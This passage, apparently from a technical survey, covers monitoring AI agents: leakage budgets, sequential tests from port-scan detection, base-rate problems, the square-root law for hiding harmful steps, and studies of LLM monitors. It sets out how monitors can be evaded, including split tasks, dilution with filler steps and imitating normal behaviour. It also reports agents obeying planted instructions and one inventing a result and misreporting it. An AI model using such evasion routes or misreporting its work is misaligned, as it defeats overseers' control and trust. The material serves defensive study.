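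A system provides *(k, ε)-information censorship* if the expected leakage from any *k* questions is at most ε for every attacker in a specified set, where each attacker has their own initial beliefs. A system that meets a given ε for one question may not meet it for ten.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple system that satisfies the definition. It gives the model's real reply with probability *t*, and otherwise a safe reply such as an empty message. The operator sets *t* to ε divided by the largest expected leakage from any single question, capped at 1. Suppose a dangerous procedure works at only one of 16 settings, all of which seem equally likely to the user. Revealing the right one leaks 4 bits. If this is the largest expected leakage and ε is 0.1, then *t* is 0.1/4, or 0.025, and the system gives the real reply to about one question in 40.

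The model also becomes less useful to honest users. If empty replies are worth nothing to them, its usefulness falls to 2.5 percent of its original value. The operator has to apply this fraction to every question, including requests for bread recipes, unless it can tell which questions are unrelated to anything forbidden.

The protection is also weaker than you might expect from the number 0.1, because it limits only an average. When the real reply comes, it contains the whole dangerous answer, and someone who asks 40 times has a 64 percent chance of getting it. By contrast, the noise in a differentially private database makes every answer inexact.

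Glukhov and colleagues prove that *k* questions leak at most *k*ε in total, plus a term for how strongly the replies depend on one another. If that term is zero, ten questions at 0.1 bits each could leak up to 1 bit. The term is zero if, for example, the right answer to the forbidden question fully determines each of the model's original replies. To keep the total for ten questions at 0.1 bits, the operator would have to reduce *t* to 0.0025 and answer only one question in 400.

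The dependence term matters when replies behave like secret shares. In the earlier two-bit XOR example, ε is zero for each bit and the dependence term accounts for the whole leak, so an operator who adds up only the separate leakages would miss it.

Any method that meets the definition loses some usefulness. Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper limit on what an honest user can learn. The limit is low when the answer the user needs is almost the same as the forbidden one and the replies cannot steer an attacker towards a permitted answer. For example, someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix needs the same facts as someone who wants to poison a neighbour.

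### Bits leaked per query

An operator might also want to know how many queries an attacker needs. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a lower bound. If each query leaks at most *I* bits about a secret, guessing the secret with an error rate of at most *e* takes *N* queries, where:

N ≥ log₂(1/*e*) / *I*

For an error rate of 1 percent and a leak of 0.1 bits per query, the attacker needs at least 67 queries, and halving the leak per query doubles that minimum.

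Kaneko and Baldwin state this formula for every kind of secret, but it is wrong for some. If the secret is a yes or a no and one query reveals it outright, the leak is 1 bit and a single query is enough. The formula would require seven for an error rate of 1 percent. Their derivation does work for secrets with many possible values. If the secret has *K* equally likely values, an attacker needs:

N ≥ [(1 − *e*) log₂ *K* − 1] / *I*

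For a 64-bit key with the same error rate and leak, this gives 624 queries, so the simpler formula is correct but far too cautious.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven language models against attempts to extract hidden instructions, obtain harmful replies or recover text the models were supposed to have forgotten. Attackers who saw only the model's replies needed about a thousand queries. The number fell to about a hundred if they also saw the probabilities the model assigned to possible words, and to a few dozen if they saw its reasoning. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries was roughly proportional to 1/*I*. Attacks that did not adapt needed far more queries and did not follow this pattern.

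This supports hiding word probabilities and reasoning from users when secrecy matters, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula. For harmful replies, the target was a yes-or-no result, so the theorem does not explain the close fit. Kaneko and Baldwin also estimated *I* with methods that give lower bounds, so the true minimum number of queries may be smaller than they calculated.

An operator who wants a guarantee must know the most that any query could leak, not just how much the tested attacks leaked. This maximum can grow as the attacker learns more. For example, asking whether a password is one particular word leaks about 0.01 bits if 1,000 words are equally likely, but a full bit once only two remain.

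### Budgets for AI systems

Differential privacy only requires the operator to decide what counts as one person's record, but a guarantee for a language model requires someone to list the forbidden questions, their forbidden answers and the attackers' possible initial beliefs. The guarantee does not cover a danger missing from the list. It also does not cover a user who has already learned half the answer elsewhere, unless the specified set of attackers includes someone like that. This approach suits a specific secret, such as an encryption key, much better than a broad category such as "help with fraud".

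The operator must also be able to count the queries and know the most that each can leak. A database query returns one number, but one reply from a language model can answer twenty questions, and one step by an agent can send a whole file. An operator who cannot estimate the leakage can still limit the size of replies or restrict the channel that carries them.

The operator also has to decide whether users share one budget or each get their own. With a shared budget, the operator does not need to know who the users are, but honest users can exhaust it. If the budget is 1 and each query uses 0.1, ten researchers asking one question each would use it up. Separate budgets avoid this, but ten people who pool their answers then have a combined budget of 10, as does one person with ten accounts. Under differential privacy, their combined answers could shift the odds by a factor of about 22,000,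 compared with 2.72 for a single budget of 1.

Renewing the budget has a similar effect over time. A monthly budget is reasonable for a key that the operator replaces every month. But a medical diagnosis or a dangerous recipe stays sensitive for years, so a monthly budget only slows the leak, just as the daily spending cap in the first section slowed the twelve payments without stopping them.

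## Port scans: adding up weak evidence over many events

Before breaking into a network, attackers often run a port scan, trying to connect to many of its addresses in search of a vulnerable server. One failed connection is weak evidence of a scan, because honest users also mistype addresses and follow dead links, but several failures in a row suggest one. A scan detector can weigh each event and add up the evidence, whereas a privacy budget counts every query against its limit, whether or not the query looks suspicious.

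### From counting connections to counting failures

Early detectors counted how many addresses an outside computer contacted within a set time. The program Snort flagged any computer that contacted 5 addresses in 60 seconds. A scanner can stay below such a limit by slowing down, and the rule also flags harmless programs that contact many servers quickly, such as search-engine crawlers.

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, looked at whether connections succeeded. Scanners rarely know which addresses are in use, so most of their attempts fail. In the records of two research laboratories, nearly all the outside computers not yet identified as malicious either reached every address they tried or reached none.

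### Wald's sequential test

Their detector, Threshold Random Walk, uses a method developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. After each event, the monitor calculates how much more likely the events so far would be if they came from a scanner than if they came from a normal user:

Λ = P(events | scanner) / P(events | normal user)

If this *likelihood ratio* reaches an upper threshold, the monitor reports a scan. If it falls to a lower threshold, the monitor classes the user as normal. Between the two thresholds, the monitor waits for another event.

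Jung and colleagues assumed that a connection succeeds with probability 0.8 for a normal user and 0.2 for a scanner. A failure therefore has probability 0.2 for a normal user and 0.8 for a scanner, so each failure multiplies Λ by 4 and each success divides it by 4. Multiplying these factors is correct if the attempts are independent.

Wald showed that the thresholds can depend only on the error rates the operator wants. For a false positive rate α and a detection rate β, they are:

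upper threshold = β/α

lower threshold = (1 − β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.99, the upper threshold is 99 and the lower one is 1/99. Three straight failures give a ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, still below the upper threshold, and a fourth raises it past the threshold to 256. Each success cancels one failure, so the monitor reports a scan when failures outnumber successes by four.

The upper threshold limits false alarms because a scanner is at least 99 times as likely as a normal user to produce any sequence that reaches it. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences shows that the detection rate must be at least 99 times the false positive rate. Since the detection rate cannot exceed 100 percent, the false positive rate cannot exceed 1/99, or about 1.01 percent. In this example it is 1/257, or about 0.4 percent, because the fourth failure takes the ratio well past 99.

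Wald's approximation gives an average of 5.4 attempts to detect a scanner, but the exact average is 6.6 because the approximation ignores the overshoot. Detection takes more attempts when scanners and normal users are more alike. If scanners succeeded 40 percent of the time, the approximate average would rise to 11.8.

### Results at two laboratories

Jung and colleagues tested the detector on one day of records from each laboratory. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBL) had 15.6 million incoming connections from about 191,000 outside computers. The much smaller International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) had about 161,000 connections from 29,500 computers. The detector needs at least four connection attempts to classify a computer, so the results cover only computers that tried four or more addresses.

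Both laboratories already used a system called Bro, which flagged a computer after it tried to contact 20 addresses. Threshold Random Walk caught every scanner that Bro had flagged, 122 at LBL and 7 at ICSI, after an average of just over four attempts. It wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 harmless computers at LBL, or 1.2 percent, and none of 96 at ICSI. Twenty-nine of those 33 were web crawlers or proxies, which pass on traffic from many users.

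A comparison at LBL, which left out known worms and some other malicious traffic, gave these results:

| Detector | Scanners detected | Flags that were correct | Average attempts before a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Random Walk | 96% | 96% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 15% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 13% | 62% | 14.1 |

The 96 percent detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the "scanners" in this comparison were computers that Jung and colleagues had classified as suspects because more than 80 percent of the addresses they tried did not respond. The detector also relies on failed connections, so the argument is nearly circular, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. The detector's speed is more convincing, because Bro identified its scanners by a different rule and needed about five times as many attempts.

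Fast detection matters because LBL automatically blocks scanners. When the blocking failed, attackers usually broke into a computer within hours, compared with days or weeks when it worked. Some worms spread so fast that even a few attempts are harmful. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) therefore combines a sequential test with a limit on how quickly a computer can open connections.

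### Why a stricter per-step monitor is no substitute

An operator could instead make a per-step monitor more sensitive. A monitor that flags every failed connection catches most scanners on their first attempt, but it also flags 20 percent of normal connections. After ten connections, 89 percent of normal users have been flagged at least once.

Suppose the operator reduces the false alarms by having the monitor flag only one failure in 200. The monitor has to choose at random, because all failures look the same to it. Its false positive rate is now 0.1 percent per step, which sounds low. But the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 200-step trajectory is:

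1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18 percent

The monitor flags only 0.4 percent of a scanner's connections, so it misses 45 percent of scanners that make 200 attempts. To limit false alarms to 1 percent of harmless trajectories, it would need a per-step false-alarm rate of about 0.005 percent, and it would then catch only 4 percent of these scanners. The sequential test uses the same events and detects more than 99 percent of scanners, after an average of about seven attempts.

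Long trajectories are harder for the sequential test too. Threshold Random Walk stops monitoring a computer after classifying it as normal, but an AI agent may behave well for a hundred steps and then read a malicious email. The operator can restart the test after each verdict, but each new test can raise a false alarm. With the settings above, 200 harmless steps contain about 30 tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 11 percent. Requiring failures to outnumber successes by six instead of four reduces this chance to about 0.5 percent, but detecting a scanner then takes about ten attempts instead of seven.

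### One harmful trajectory in 100,000

When harm is rare, most alarms can be false, as in the first section's example of 10 harmful tasks in 10,000. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both and has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent raises about 100 false alarms a day, so only 2 percent of its alarms are correct. For two-thirds of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.001 percent.

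The same calculation applies to AI agents. Suppose one trajectory in 100,000 is harmful and a monitor detects 99 percent of harmful trajectories:

| False positive rate per trajectory | False alarms per 100,000 trajectories | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 50% |

The per-step monitor with a 0.1 percent false positive rate does not reach the first row. If each trajectory has 200 steps, it wrongly flags about 18,000 trajectories.

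Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because there is only one harmful trajectory to find. Axelsson also expected staff to stop responding to a detector that is usually wrong. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm when half of its warnings are false.

Adding up evidence makes very low false positive rates easier to achieve. Before monitoring begins, the odds of harm are 1 to 99,999. If each suspicious event multiplies those odds by 4, as a failed connection does, it takes nine events to make harm more likely than not. The odds are then about 2.6 to 1, so about 72 percent of alarms would be correct. If harm were a thousand times rarer, it would take only five more events to reach about the same odds.

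The port-scan detector avoided this problem because scanners were common. Among the LBL computers that tried at least four addresses, malicious ones outnumbered harmless ones by about five to one. The same detector would produce mostly false alarms if only one computer in 100,000 were a scanner.

### What the test requires

Wald's test requires models of both normal and harmful behaviour. For port scans, each model is a single number, the chance that a connection succeeds. AI agents do many kinds of work, and nobody knows in advance how often a harmful plan will produce a particular kind of step.

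One solution is to learn the two models from examples. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses separate models to score each step of an AI system's work. From past trajectories, the method learns which sequences of scores are typical of success and which of failure, and it updates the likelihood ratio after every step. If the ratio were exact, stopping a trajectory when the ratio reached 1/α would keep the false positive rate at or below α, however long the trajectory. Because the ratio is an estimate, the method uses additional successful trajectories to set the threshold.

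In one test, on questions that required several facts, the false positive rate was capped at 40 percent. The method flagged 78 percent of the failures and 31 percent of the successes. Acting on the raw scores flagged 84 percent of the failures but also 60 percent of the successes. This is good evidence that the method controls false alarms, but the failures were wrong answers rather than misuse, and the false positive rate was far too high for finding rare misuse.

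Lower false positive rates require many more harmless trajectories to verify. Sadhuka and colleagues' formula requires at least 459 for 99 percent confidence that the rate is at most 1 percent, and about 460,000 for 99 percent confidence that it is at most 0.001 percent. A large company may have that many harmless trajectories, but it will have few harmful ones, and the next harmful plan may not resemble them. A poor model of harm can greatly reduce the detection rate, but the limit on false positives still holds because it depends only on the harmless trajectories.

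The steps must also provide separate evidence. If one broken server causes four failures, multiplying the odds by 4 each time counts the same fault four times. Threshold Random Walk reduces this problem by counting only the first attempt to reach each address. Models of normal behaviour can become outdated too. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) re-examined scan detection in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* because computers and services on many networks now come and go, which can make legitimate connections fail.

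Finally, the monitor must correctly group events by actor. Jung and colleagues treated each internet address as one actor and did not try to detect scans spread over several addresses. If 40 addresses each make one failed attempt, each has a ratio of only 4. Together, the 40 failures would be overwhelming evidence, but only if the monitor linked the addresses. An AI company faces the same problem when one actor uses several accounts. Treating several people as one actor also causes errors, as with the proxies at LBL, where one address carried many people's traffic.

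### The square-root law

An attacker could try to avoid detection by spreading a few harmful steps among many harmless ones. Under the *square-root law*, the amount of activity the attacker can hide from a watcher who combines *n* observations can grow only in proportion to √*n*. The law was first studied in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking data such as photographs.

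*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives a simple version that also works for an agent's steps. Suppose a monitor marks 10 percent of harmless steps and 50 percent of harmful steps as odd. In 10,000 harmless steps, it will mark about 1,000 as odd, with a standard deviation of 30. Replacing a harmless step with a harmful one adds 0.4 odd steps on average, so replacing 75 adds 30, which could easily be chance. A monitor with its threshold halfway between the two averages, 1,000 and 1,030, would flag about 31 percent of harmless trajectories and miss about 31 percent of harmful ones.

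Random variation grows with the square root of the number of steps, because many of the ups and downs cancel out:

| Total steps | Typical variation | Harmful steps that add the same amount | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 75 | 0.75% |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 750 | 0.075% |
| 100,000,000 | 3,000 | 7,500 | 0.0075% |

An agent that made 0.75 percent of a million steps harmful would add 3,000 odd-looking steps, ten times the typical variation, and the monitor would almost certainly notice. More generally, Ker's theorem shows that some detector becomes as accurate as the watcher likes if the number of altered items grows faster than the square root of the total number of items, while every detector eventually does little better than guessing if it grows more slowly.

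Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a similar law for radio. A sender hides a weak signal in the background noise at a watcher's receiver. If the signal has power *P* and the noise has power σ², the total variation distance between noise alone and noise with the signal is at most about:

(*P*/2σ²) × √(*n*/2)

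To keep this distance small as *n* grows, the sender must reduce *P* in proportion to 1/√*n*. The number of bits the receiver gets is roughly proportional to *n* × *P*, so it grows as √*n*. Bash and colleagues also proved that if the sender tries to exceed this growth, either the receiver cannot read the message reliably or the watcher can detect it with almost no errors. The watcher can do this just by measuring the average power, without knowing the code.

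Under this law, the time an agent needs to hide a plan grows faster than the number of harmful steps in it. In the example above, 12 harmful steps add no more than the typical variation if the agent takes 256 steps in total. Hiding 120 harmful steps equally well takes 25,600 steps in total. At 200 steps a day, the first plan takes just over a day and the second about four months. The law therefore limits a plan that needs many harmful steps, such as copying a large file in small pieces, much more than one that needs only a few. It does not limit the damage each step does.

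### Conditions for the law

The square root law does not require completely independent observations. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended it to data in which each item depends on the one before. Experiments with real steganography methods also found the pattern. Some uncertainty about timing makes only a small difference. A sender who secretly chooses one of *T* time slots can send an amount that grows as √(*n* log *T*), up to a maximum proportional to *n*, according to *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026).

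Uncertainty about normal behaviour matters much more. Suppose the monitor's operator knows only that between 10 and 11 percent of an agent's harmless steps look odd. If the true rate is 10 percent, the agent can make 2.5 percent of its steps harmful while keeping the overall share of odd-looking steps at 11 percent. In a million steps, that allows 25,000 harmful ones instead of about 750. Watching for longer does not help. ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026), in *From Classical to Quantum Channels*, list this kind of uncertainty among the known ways for hidden communication to grow in proportion to *n*.

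The law also assumes that hidden activity changes what the watcher observes. If harmful steps look odd exactly as often as harmless ones, each step has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the product of a million such ratios is still 1. Hidden activity can then grow in proportion to *n*. ZivariFard and colleagues show that a mixture of actions can have the same effect even if each kind, used alone, would change what the watcher observes. For example, suppose harmless steps look odd 10 percent of the time, one kind of harmful step never does, and another does half the time. Using the first harmful kind four times as often as the second gives the same 10 percent rate. Recording more detail about each step makes such a match harder to achieve.

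Perfect imitation requires exact knowledge of what normal activity looks like. Filler and colleagues thought nobody was likely to have that knowledge of complex data such as digital photographs. An AI agent may have an advantage when it writes its own emails, because its usual writing is part of what the monitor treats as normal.

Steps that carry no evidence individually may still carry it together, as in the earlier two-bit XOR example. In that example, a sequential test that scores one bit at a time never accumulates any evidence. Scoring the bits in pairs gives the answer after the first pair, but it requires knowing which steps to compare.

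## AI monitors that read the whole sequence of an agent's steps

Operators often use a second language model as the monitor because nobody has the figures that Wald's test needs for most of an AI agent's work. The monitor reads the agent's record and estimates how suspicious the work is. It can pick up clues that nobody listed in advance, but it lacks the test's guarantee, so operators have to try it out to learn how often it is right.

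### What the monitor reads and how it scores

Pramod and colleagues compared several ways of setting up such a monitor in October 2026. Four of them show the main choices:

| Monitor | What it sees | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | The agent's latest message | The action in that message |
| Whole record, intent | Everything so far | What the tasks add up to |
| Whole record, action | Everything so far | The agent's latest action |
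| Extract and evaluate | Quotes that another model picks from the record | The quotes |

The first of the four monitors is a per-step monitor, and the other three are trajectory-level monitors. All four are general-purpose language models with written instructions. Each writes a few sentences of reasoning before giving a suspicion score. The same model can give different scores to the same record, so Pramod and colleagues usually averaged the scores from five attempts.

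The test also included *guard models*, which developers train specifically to classify text. A guard model reads a list of forbidden categories and answers "safe" or "unsafe". None of the guard models tested had a category for an agent that obeys an instruction planted in an email.

Rereading the whole record at every step takes a lot of computation. Over a 50-step trajectory, a monitor that reads only the newest step each time reads 50 steps in total, while one that rereads the whole record reads 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275. Over 500 steps, the second monitor reads 125,250. If it stores and reuses its computation for text it has already read, it does less work, but a long record still takes more computation to check than a short one.

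The operator also has to decide whether the monitor should block actions or only report them. A blocking monitor must finish its check before the action takes effect, so every check delays the agent. A monitor that only reports can run overnight, but staff may not learn of a stolen file until the next morning.

### Records too long to read at once

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so a monitor may be shown only a *window* of the most recent steps. Suppose an agent changes a supplier's bank account number at step 12 and pays the supplier at step 140. If the window holds 20 steps, the monitor never sees both actions together, and the payment looks routine.

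A summary can cover an agent's earliest steps, but a model writes it before the later steps happen, so it may omit details that turn out to matter. "Updated supplier records" is a fair summary of step 12, but it omits the one fact that would make the later payment look odd. Anthropic's summaries of summaries, described in the first section, can lose such details at either stage.

The extract-and-evaluate monitor chooses its quotes again each time the agent acts, so it can go back to step 12 when the payment comes up. Pramod and colleagues adapted it from earlier research that found monitors often do better when they see less. The method needs two model calls for each of the agent's messages, and the first model still has to read the whole record. It therefore helps when a long record makes a monitor less accurate, but not when the record is too long for any model to read.

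A monitor can also keep a running list of suspicious facts and read it alongside each new step. This resembles the port-scan detector, which stores one ratio instead of every connection. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were only shown more of the history missed the task, and only one that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught it. Such a list does not help with steps that look innocent when they happen, because the monitor would not have added them.

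### Two studies of split tasks

*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* (2025) tested existing language models as monitors on 50 agent tasks, in areas such as fraud and harassment. Splitting harmful tasks into harmless-looking subtasks made agents much more willing to do them. For example, the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 50 to 10 percent. The monitors had to judge from the subtasks whether the user's intention was malicious, and the best was 86 percent accurate.

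The monitors were considerably more accurate when shown the harmful goal outright. They could recognise a harmful goal but often failed to infer it from its parts. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the experimenters mixed in unrelated harmless subtasks. Simple changes to the instructions did not reliably help, and neither did combining several monitors or using a more capable model.

An accuracy of 86 percent also doesn't separate missed harm from false alarms, and that distinction matters a great deal when misuse is rare.

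*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper by Chen, Joshi and colleagues, reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. It covers 4,634 tasks, including agent tasks, image generation and question answering, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. On average, the split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87 percent of the time. The monitor is a small, cheap model that rereads the user's requests as each new one arrives and judges them together. With carefully written instructions, it stopped 93 percent of the attacks. It outperformed the larger reasoning model o3-mini and the guard model Llama Guard 4, while cutting costs by 90 percent and delay by half.

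Chen and colleagues also report that the monitor stayed robust when they added large numbers of random tasks and used automated attacks against it. Pramod and colleagues, who reused the agent tasks, describe the same study as showing that filler tasks make harm harder to recognise. Both descriptions can be accurate if filler lowered detection only moderately. The results probably differ from those of the 2025 study largely because that study tried only basic changes to the instructions.

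Pramod and colleagues' tests support the high detection rate. They gave instructions from Chen and colleagues' study to a different model, Google's Gemma 4, and capped false positives at 10 percent. Two of the versions caught 94 and 95 percent of the harmful split tasks.

The single-message monitor caught 78 percent under the same limit, which is surprisingly high for a monitor that never sees two steps together. Many pieces of these tasks must look suspicious on their own, unlike the shares in Shamir's scheme. A benchmark with better-disguised pieces would be harder for the single-message monitor, and perhaps for the others too.

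### The same text in harmful and harmless records

Monitors that do well at catching harmful tasks split across innocuous-looking steps can fail completely when the harmful instruction is planted in an email or other tool output that the agent reads. Pramod and colleagues tested this on 2,828 records of agents encountering such instructions. A record is harmful if the agent obeys the planted instruction and harmless if the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task.

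The whole-record monitor that judged intent scored only 0.52 on these records, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did poorly because the planted instruction appears in both kinds of record, so its presence does not show what the agent did. When Pramod and colleagues told the monitor to judge the agent's latest action instead, the score rose to 0.985. On split tasks, the same change lowered the score only slightly, from 0.960 to 0.952.

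Operators can easily make this improvement because the monitor reads the same record in both cases. It also avoids the need for separate monitors for malicious users and malicious emails.

### When a flag is early enough

Most tests count a flag anywhere in a harmful record as a success. Chen and colleagues' benchmark requires the flag to come no later than the subtask that makes the harm possible, but accepts any earlier flag. Pramod and colleagues limit both how early and how late the flag can come. Their *harm window* opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes with the tool call that accomplishes the overall goal.

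In one example, an agent helps to steal passwords. At message 25 it commits to sending a fraudulent email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 25 is in time, even though the agent has not yet stolen anything. A flag at message 71 is too late, and one at message 1 is too early because the agent has done nothing wrong. The typical window for a timely flag is 10 messages long for split tasks and 2 for planted instructions.

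With Gemma 4 as the monitor and false positives limited to 10 percent, the results were:

| Monitor | Split tasks: flagged | Split tasks: first flag in window | Planted instructions: flagged | Planted instructions: first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole record, intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | Could not meet the limit | Could not meet the limit |
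| Whole record, action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Extract and evaluate | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Each percentage uses the threshold that gives the best result in its column, which makes the timing figures somewhat optimistic. When Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on separate data, the share of split tasks flagged in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Nearly all the badly timed flags on split tasks came too early. If the operator only wants to prevent harm, stopping a harmful task early is a success, and the 10 percent limit already accounts for harmless tasks that the monitor stops by mistake. But a reviewer who receives a flag at message 5 may find nothing wrong and let the agent continue. Pramod and colleagues read 21 early flags and found that many concerned preparatory steps and only one had no harmful content before it. Allowing flags up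 to four messages before the window raised the share counted as in time by 14 to 27 percentage points for the monitors they compared.

The exact start of the window is also uncertain. A language model selected it for the split tasks, and a second model, run on 40 records as a check, selected the same message in only 67.5 percent of them.

A clearer weakness appeared when the agent refused to cooperate. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful records up to the point where the agent would have committed to harm, then had it refuse. With most of the models they tried, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these records. An operator who blocked every flagged conversation would interrupt many that the agent had already handled safely.

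All the records in this benchmark are simulations completed by one model, Gemma 4. Pramod and colleagues caution that good results do not measure robustness against someone trying to evade the monitor.

### A monitor that can ask questions

A monitor has options between blocking a conversation and letting it continue. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, June 2026) introduced TrajSafe, a monitor that reads a chat before each of the assistant's replies. It can stay silent or send the assistant private advice. For example, it may advise the assistant to ask the user what the work is for, leave out a dangerous detail, steer towards a safer goal or refuse outright.

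Asking the user a question can give a monitor evidence that the record does not contain. A user who requests a list of a company's senior staff might be a recruiter or a fraudster, and the request alone may not show which. A fraudster can lie about the purpose, but the monitor can check whether later requests fit the answer.

Guo and colleagues trained TrajSafe on simulated conversations, using a reward that balances safety against unnecessary interference:

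reward = ½(1 − *h*) + ½*s*

Here *h* is how harmful the conversation turned out to be, from 0 to 1, and *s* scores whether the monitor intervened the right amount. If the user's goal is harmless, *s* is 1 only if the monitor never intervenes. A single intervention in a four-turn conversation reduces *s* to 0.225, so the reward for a completely harmless conversation falls from 1 to about 0.61. If the goal is malicious, *s* is 0 if the monitor never intervenes and 1 if it intervenes once or twice. Each further intervention lowers *s* by 0.3.

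The monitor must learn to infer from the conversation whether a goal is harmless or malicious, because it never receives that information. Another model supplies *h*, so if that model misses some kind of harm, TrajSafe can receive a high reward for missing it too.

Tests by Guo and colleagues show why a monitor should look beyond the latest request. The researchers compared asking for a harmful result in one message with working towards it over several turns, about four on average. Using several turns raised the harm score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from about 10 to 86 percent. It raised the score of GPT-5-mini, a stronger model that refused every direct request, from 0 to 14 percent.

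In reported tests on three models, TrajSafe reduced harm more than existing external safeguards on every model, and seldom caused the assistant to refuse harmless requests. However, the tests used chats with simulated users. An agent with tools can do damage between user messages, before a monitor that checks only once per reply checks again.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A flag on a 50-step trajectory is much more useful if it includes the number of the harmful step, because staff then know what to inspect and perhaps undo. Language models are noticeably worse at finding that step than at judging the trajectory as a whole.

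*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 596 trajectories, averaging 24 steps, in which the harm comes from the agent's own mistakes rather than from an attack. In one case, an agent is looking up hotel addresses when the request for one hotel fails. It invents that address and tells the user it found them all. In other cases, an agent sends a payment without confirming the recipient, or books a hotel when the user asked only for a comparison.

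The benchmark scores models by F1, which combines the share of real problems they find with the share of their flags that are correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 536 synthetic trajectories as risky or safe, and its F1 averaged over the two classes was about 80 out of 100. That is a good result, because a monitor that called every trajectory risky would score only about 43, even though three quarters of them were risky.

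When the model also had to name the risky steps and sort each mistake into one of five categories, its score fell to 46. With twelve finer categories it fell to 36, and no model reached 37. The scores were this low even though a step counted as correct if it was within three steps of the right one. But they also reflect classification errors, so a monitor that pointed to the failed hotel lookup but put it in the wrong category would get no credit, even though it would have led a reviewer to the right place.

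The test may also be easier than real work because it leaves out many of the ambiguous cases that a monitor would meet in practice. Three people checked each of the 1,147 candidate synthetic trajectories, and Wang and colleagues kept only those that all three accepted. The reviewers disagreed on almost 29 percent of the candidates.

### Checking the world as well as the record

All these monitors depend on the agent's record, but some harm does not appear there. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a presentation to an internal mailing list, and one address on the list belongs to an outsider. The record shows only a routine email, so a monitor would have to look up the list's members to notice the problem.

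*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, November 2026) compared two judges that used the same language model and the same list of possible harms. One read the agent's instructions, actions and final message. The other had access to none of this, but could use read-only tools to inspect the files, accounts and web pages that the agent left behind.

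They tested the judges in three environments. The first two come from a collection called DecodingTrust, in which agents work with files or a web browser. The third, OS-Harm, contains desktop tasks that people had already labelled as harmful or harmless. The table shows the share of harmful cases each method caught:

| Environment | Harmful cases | Record judge | World judge | Either judge flags | One judge with both sources |
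|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| Desktop | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% | 69% |

Of the 127 harmful cases, both judges caught 66, the world judge alone caught 33, and the record judge alone caught 10. Neither caught the other 18. The difference between the judges was largest in the browser, where a record of clicks shows little about their effects, while the effect of a typed command is usually clear from its text.

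The world judge also has blind spots. It could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed, whereas the record contained the deletion command. It also missed harm that had not yet taken effect when it checked. On the desktop tasks, it missed cases where the agent obeyed a malicious instruction but changed nothing. The people who labelled those tasks worked from the records, so they were unlikely to label harm that left no sign there, which gives the record judge an advantage on those tasks.

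A single judge given both sources had a lower detection rate than separate judges in all three environments, although the difference in the first two was only one or two cases. The judge's tool use is stronger evidence against combining the sources. On the desktop tasks, the world judge made about 24 tool calls per case, but fewer than 13 when it also had the record, even though its budget was the same. It apparently relied on the record instead of checking for itself.

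That is risky because the agent writes part of the record. In the file and browser tests, the record judge missed 31 harmful cases. In 27 of them, the judge justified its verdict by calling the action authorised, routine or in line with instructions.

Flagging a case when either judge objects also raises more false alarms. On 86 harmless desktop tasks, the record judge raised 6 false alarms, the world judge 14, and the combination 15. An operator could instead accept the verdict when the judges agree and send the other cases to a person. On the desktop tasks, this settled 84 percent of cases automatically. The error rate on those cases was 15 percent, compared with 20 percent when the combined verdict decided every case.

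Setia and colleagues suggest running the world judge on test tasks to discover kinds of harm that existing checks miss, then writing cheap, fixed checks for them. In the mailing-list example, a rule could look for outside addresses before every internal email, which would prevent the leak instead of finding it afterwards. They do not propose the judge itself as a live monitor. Its results vary, and it costs about 51 cents per desktop task with GPT-4.1, or about 3.6 cents with a DeepSeek model.

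### Monitoring in practice

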